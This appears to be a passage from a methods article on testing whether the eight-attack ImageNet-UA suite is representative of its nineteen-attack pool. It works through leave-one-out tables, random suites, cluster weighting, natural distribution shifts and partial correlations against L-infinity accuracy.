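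The evaluator can also set the criteria for success in advance. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can predict the effects of changes in a company, compares its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on 33 real changes. Before the benchmark runs, its designers required a rank correlation of at least 0.6, and at least 0.4 after removing any one data source or any one model. The correlation was 0.92, and it fell no lower than 0.73 when a data source was removed and 0.90 when a model was removed. The paper marks one further criterion as added after the benchmark results were seen, so readers can discount it.

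A vague rule defeats the purpose, because two people who applied the ImageNet-UA criteria of diversity and effectiveness to the same nineteen attacks could easily pick different suites. A rule such as "the strongest attack in each of these eight families, measured on these three networks" would leave much less room for disagreement. Even a precise rule can be influenced by what the evaluator already knows, since anyone who has read the robustness literature has a fair idea of which attacks give results that correlate with L-infinity accuracy, and could write a rule that happens to exclude them.

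### Publish results for the whole pool

The evaluator next runs every attack in the pool on every model in the analysis and publishes a table with a row per model and a column per attack. The evaluator then computes the same score and the same baseline correlation for the pool and for the suite, and reports them side by side. For a worst-case score, the table must also record which inputs each attack succeeded on, because that score can't be computed from averages alone.

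Checking a suite of eight attacks against a full pool of nineteen takes more than twice as many attack runs as using the suite alone. But most of the extra runs are needed only once, since later users can run just the suite.

A full table can still mislead if some attacks are badly implemented or if the evaluator removed some before making the table. The evaluator should therefore include the results of any attack that failed on every model, or at least explain why it was left out. Publishing the attacks may let developers train against them, but the evaluator can release the scores and keep the attacks private.

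### Leave out each attack and draw random suites

The evaluator can use the table to recompute the results for other suites without running another attack. The simplest way is to remove one attack at a time. The table below shows the results of doing this for the ten models that Kaufmann and colleagues list in full.

| Attack left out | Correlation with L-infinity | ResNet-50, L2-trained | ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | Top model |
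|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 13.9 | 10.0 | DINOv2 |
| JPEG | 0.19 | 10.2 | 10.4 | DINOv2 |
| Snow | 0.31 | 13.7 | 9.2 | DINOv2 |
| Wood | 0.37 | 13.1 | 8.0 | DINOv2 |
| Pixel | 0.45 | 14.5 | 10.6 | DINOv2 |
| Glitch | 0.47 | 14.1 | 9.3 | DINOv2 |
| Gabor | 0.54 | 15.5 | 11.2 | DINOv2 |
| Elastic | 0.56 | 14.2 | 9.7 | ViT |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.56 | 15.8 | 11.3 | ViT |

With all eight attacks, the ResNet-50 trained against L2 beats the one trained against L-infinity by 3.9 points. Without JPEG it trails by 0.2, while removing any other attack leaves it ahead by roughly 4 points or more. Its lead therefore depends on including JPEG. Kaufmann and colleagues use this comparison to recommend L2 training as a strong baseline for future work. Their other evidence is mixed. On ImageNet-100, the best L2-trained network leads 25.0 to 17.5. On CIFAR-10, L2 training leads 45.8 to 41.5 in one set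 of results and trails 21.4 to 39.8 in another.

DINOv2's first place is fragile as well, since it depends on including both Elastic and Kaleidoscope.

Leaving out one model at a time is also useful, because in this benchmark one model can matter almost as much as one attack. Without the hardened ViT, the correlation between the eight-attack score and L-infinity accuracy falls to 0.28, and without DINOv2 it rises to 0.55.

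To check whether the suite as a whole is unusual, which removing one attack doesn't show, the evaluator draws many random suites of the same size from the pool and computes each one's correlation with the baseline. The evaluator then reports the share with a lower correlation than the chosen suite's. There are 75,582 ways to choose eight attacks from nineteen, but a thousand random draws would estimate this share accurately enough. Readers ought to know if the chosen suite is at an extreme, as the six-attack suite without Snow and JPEG was.

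An extreme position needs an explanation, but there may be a good one, such as that the benchmark is meant only for attacks that move pixels. A position near the middle is reassuring only to the extent that the pool itself is representative. If most of the pool consists of variants of one attack, those variants will dominate most random suites too, and a balanced suite will look extreme. The evaluator can reduce this problem by also drawing suites that take the same number of attacks from each family.

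### Select on some models and report on others

Choosing attacks by their correlations and then reporting those correlations on the same models is the circular analysis that Kriegeskorte and colleagues described. An evaluator can avoid this by splitting the models before selection, choosing the suite on one part, and computing the reported figures on the other. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) does this for language-model benchmarks and also tests the selections on models released later. Later models are a harder and more useful test because users will mostly run the benchmark on models its designers never saw.

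Closely related models should stay in the same half of the split. If six versions of one network are divided between the half used to select attacks and the half used to report results, the second half is hardly independent of the first.

The figures also depend on which models are in the reporting half. In the earlier six-attack version of ImageNet-UA, leaving out the one undefended network lowers the score's correlation with L-infinity robustness from 0.79 to 0.59.

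Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied this problem with more than 40 language-model benchmarks and over 200 models. They mostly used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.57 means the benchmarks agree on the order of about 79% of pairs, and 0.82 means they agree on about 91%.

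They found that several ordinary choices can change the conclusion:

- **The reference benchmark.** Alpaca v2, a test of following instructions, had a correlation of 0.82 with LMSys Arena, where people vote on answers, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both references are supposed to measure similar abilities. LMSys Arena's own correlations with six other benchmarks ran from 0.36 to 0.87.
- **The number of models.** With small sets of models, the correlation between two benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to about 0.25 from one set to another. For LMSys Arena and MT-Bench it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99.
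- **The spread of ability.** Agreement was lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among models drawn at random. Two benchmarks could agree well overall and disagree about the top five.
- **The type of correlation.** Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations on the same data, so a fixed threshold such as 0.7 is much easier to pass with one than with the other.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range of models, and reporting results for both wide and narrow ranges of ability. They also recommend combining several reference benchmarks into one, and comparing a benchmark's correlation with that reference to the correlations other benchmarks achieve. Together these steps cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

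A smaller spread makes a result more repeatable, but not necessarily more relevant. If a paper claims that its suite differs from L-infinity accuracy, a correlation with an average of many robustness tests doesn't settle the claim, so the evaluator should also report the suite's correlation with L-infinity accuracy. Comparison with other benchmarks is also limited, because if they are all nearly identical, even a slightly different suite will count as disagreeing with them.

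Narrow ranges matter most to people choosing between the best models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested 209 comparisons between closely ranked recent language models and found that as more benchmarks were pooled, their combined scores better predicted the models' order on a benchmark left out of the pool. Near the ceiling, however, some pairs differed by a single answer out of 180, and careful selection cannot make such a difference informative.

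Low agreement can also come from unreliable scores. If repeated runs of the same benchmark correlate at 0.8, the expected correlation between two such benchmarks that measure exactly the same thing is only √(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.8. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applies convergent and discriminant validity to 56 AI benchmarks, excludes those with unreliable model rankings. An evaluator can likewise identify and exclude unreliable attacks by running each one twice with different random seeds.

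### Predict attacks outside the suite

A model's score on a representative suite should predict how it does under attacks outside the suite. We can check this by taking a set of models and computing the correlation between their suite scores and their scores under an omitted attack, or the share of variance in the latter that the suite scores explain. The next table shows the results for ImageNet-UA when each attack is left out in turn and predicted from the mean of the other seven.

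| Omitted attack | Correlation with the other seven | Correlation with L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Pixel | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Glitch | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Elastic | 0.61 | −0.24 |
| Gabor | 0.61 | −0.20 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.48 | −0.24 |
| Snow | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| JPEG | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The suite predicts six of the eight attacks better than L-infinity accuracy does. The exceptions are JPEG and Snow, the two that an evaluator would drop because they track the baseline. They are the hardest attacks in the suite to replace, because results under the other attacks predict them poorly. These figures are rough because they come from ten models (the 95% interval for Wood runs from 0.47 to 0.96), but the difference between the two columns is large.

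The result will look too good if the suite still contains a near-copy of the omitted attack. Leaving out a whole family of attacks at a time is a stricter test, and using an attack invented after the suite was fixed is stricter still. Che and colleagues came close to the last of these tests when the UK AI Security Institute supplied an attack that most of them knew nothing about.

This check also exposes a weakness in choosing attacks for their variety. Smola compares several rules for picking a few benchmarks from many. One of them maximises entropy, which in practice means adding the benchmark that the current selection predicts worst. Such a rule likes outliers, and an outlier that correlates with nothing else represents only itself. Smola gets better predictions from a rule called facility location, which gives each benchmark in the pool credit for its best stand-in within the selection:

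$$F(A) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{i \in A} \max(r_{ij}, 0)$$

Here *A* is the selection, *N* is the size of the pool, and *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between benchmarks *i* and *j*. On eleven tables of public results, facility location was never significantly worse than entropy at predicting the scores of held-out models, and was often significantly better. Those tables hold language-model and text-embedding scores, so the result may not carry over to attacks. But a rule that picks the attacks least like everything else has the same flaw wherever it is used.

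### An outside criterion: natural shifts

The omitted attacks considered so far come from the same pool as the suite. A more demanding criterion is whether the suite predicts robustness to changes from outside that pool. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked which suites of artificial corruptions best predict how well classifiers handle images that differ naturally from their training data.

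Laugros and colleagues began with 40 corruptions and computed the overlapping score, their measure of transfer through training, for every pair. Each corruption then had 40 scores, and a clustering program grouped corruptions with similar scores into six categories. Five were easy to interpret (spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour distortion), and the sixth was a mixture. To test the categories, they ran 21 varied models on all 40 corruptions. The accuracy losses had an average correlation of 0.67 between corruptions in the same category and 0.10 between corruptions in different categories.

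They then built 1,000 random suites of each type and correlated the 21 models' average accuracy loss on each suite with their loss on five natural test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-v2, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), ImageNet-Sketch, and ObjectNet (objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds).

| Categories in the suite | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Average correlation with natural shifts |
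|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

For suites of the same size, covering more categories improved the prediction. Six corruptions from six categories did about as well as twelve from four, so an evaluator with limited compute would do better to cover more categories than to add more corruptions. The existing benchmarks ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P did worse on average, with correlations of at most about 0.70.

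The differences are small, though. With 21 models, the interval around a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.45 to 0.89, which covers every figure in the table. The comparisons are more precise than that suggests, because all the suites were compared on the same models and test sets, but a different set of models could change the order. The new suites' advantage over ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P also depended on the target. Laugros and colleagues don't know why both predicted ImageNet-v2 better than the new suites did, with correlations of at least 0.86 compared with 0.79.

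A second comparison shows that resembling real conditions does not make a test representative of them. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label each part of a street scene on artificially corrupted pictures and on photographs taken at night or in bad weather. The mean score over 15 artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on the real photographs, but the correlations for individual corruptions varied widely.

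| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. An evaluator who dropped frost because no one had asked about it would have lost the better predictor. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the 0.76 that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones. That conclusion seems fair for ranking networks on average, but relying on it would be risky for someone whose cars mainly have to drive in fog.

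Neither study involves an adversary. The nearest equivalent for attacks would be a record of successful attacks on deployed models. If a suite's results predicted those successes, that would be better evidence that the suite is representative than any correlation within a pool of attacks.

### Weight clusters, not single attacks

The evaluator can average scores within clusters of similar attacks, then across clusters, so that near-duplicates don't dominate the mean. Near-duplicates are common. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.99 between two mathematics benchmarks, OlympiadBench and OmniMath. Averaging these two with a third test would give their shared ranking about two-thirds of the weight.

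Laugros and colleagues measured how imbalance among corruption categories affects a suite's correlation with the natural shifts. They started with suites of twelve corruptions, two from each of six categories, and swapped corruptions to make the categories uneven without emptying any of them. The average correlation fell from 0.740 for perfectly balanced suites to 0.680 for very unbalanced ones. Mild imbalance made almost no difference, so one extra blur corruption is not a concern.

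Cluster weights have a large effect on ImageNet-UA. Snow and JPEG, which have a correlation of 0.89, can form one cluster, and Pixel, Glitch, Gabor, Kaleidoscope and Elastic can form another. Wood falls between the two. If Wood counts as a third cluster and each cluster gets equal weight, the score's correlation with L-infinity accuracy rises from 0.44 under the plain mean to 0.71. If Wood joins Snow and JPEG, the correlation rises to 0.61. In both cases the hardened ViT replaces DINOv2 in first place. The plain mean therefore makes the benchmark look more distinct from L-infinity accuracy than either cluster-weighted mean does, even though all three include the same attacks.

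This doesn't prove that the plain mean is wrong. The clusters come from only ten models, and the choice of cluster for Wood changes the correlation by 0.10. With few models, it is safer to define the clusters before computing the score, based on how the attacks work. Reporting both the plain and weighted scores shows readers how much the result depends on the weights.

### Ask what the suite adds to the baseline

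The last check is the one that bears most directly on a claim of distinctness. Since noise alone can produce a low correlation with the baseline, the evaluator should ask whether the suite predicts some third result, such as an omitted attack, among models with the same baseline score. The partial correlation does this:

$$r_{sy \cdot b} = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{sb}\,r_{by}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sb}^2)(1-r_{by}^2)}}$$

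Here *s* is the suite's score, *y* the result to be predicted and *b* the baseline. If Elastic is omitted from ImageNet-UA, for example, the score on the other seven attacks has a correlation of 0.61 with Elastic and 0.56 with the baseline, L-infinity accuracy. L-infinity accuracy has a correlation of −0.24 with Elastic. The numerator is then 0.61 + 0.13 and the denominator is 0.80, so the partial correlation is 0.93, whereas pure noise would have given a value near zero.

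The square of the partial correlation is the share of the baseline's unexplained variance that the suite explains. If the baseline leaves little variance unexplained, the suite can add only a little, even when the partial correlation is high.

| Omitted attack | Variance explained by L-infinity accuracy | Partial correlation with the other seven | Variance the other seven add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 6% | 0.93 | 82 points |
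| Snow | 94% | 0.73 | 3 points |
| JPEG | 78% | 0.18 | Under 1 point |

The suite provides almost all the useful information for Elastic and adds practically nothing for JPEG. For Snow, it explains about half of the variance that the baseline misses, but the baseline misses only 6%. An evaluator should therefore report the added variance next to the partial correlation.

If the baseline is a noisy or weak measure of L-infinity robustness, any suite will look more useful than it is, because part of what it adds may just be a better measurement of the same thing. ImageNet-UA's baseline has this problem because DINOv2's L-infinity score is false and half the models score near zero. The core attacks may also agree with one another for the wrong reason, because they share a search method. Ten models are also too few for a precise estimate, and the interval around Snow's 0.73 runs from about 0.13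 to 0.94.

### A reporting table

An evaluator could publish the results of all seven checks in a table like the one below. The last column uses data for the ten models and eight attacks in the 2023 ImageNet-UA table, with a dash where an entry needs other information.

| Item | What to enter | ImageNet-UA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The attacks that the suite should represent, and their weights | Attacks unseen in training, equal weights |
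| Pool and suite | Number of attacks in each | 19 and 8 |
| Selection rule | The rule, and the date on which it was fixed | Diversity and effectiveness across model scale; – |
| Baseline correlation | For the suite and for the whole pool | 0.44; – |
| One attack left out | Lowest and highest baseline correlation | 0.19 and 0.56 |
| One model left out | Lowest and highest baseline correlation | 0.28 and 0.55 |
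| Random suites | Share with a lower baseline correlation than the chosen suite | – |
| Held-out models | Number, and baseline correlation on them | – |
| Omitted attacks | Lowest and average correlation with the rest of the suite | 0.25 and 0.59 |
| Cluster weights | Baseline correlation with equal weight for each cluster | 0.61 or 0.71 |
| Added to the baseline | Least and most variance added for an omitted attack | Under 1 point and 82 points |
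| Fragile comparisons | Rankings that change when one attack is left out | L2 against L-infinity training (JPEG); first place (Elastic or Kaleidoscope) |
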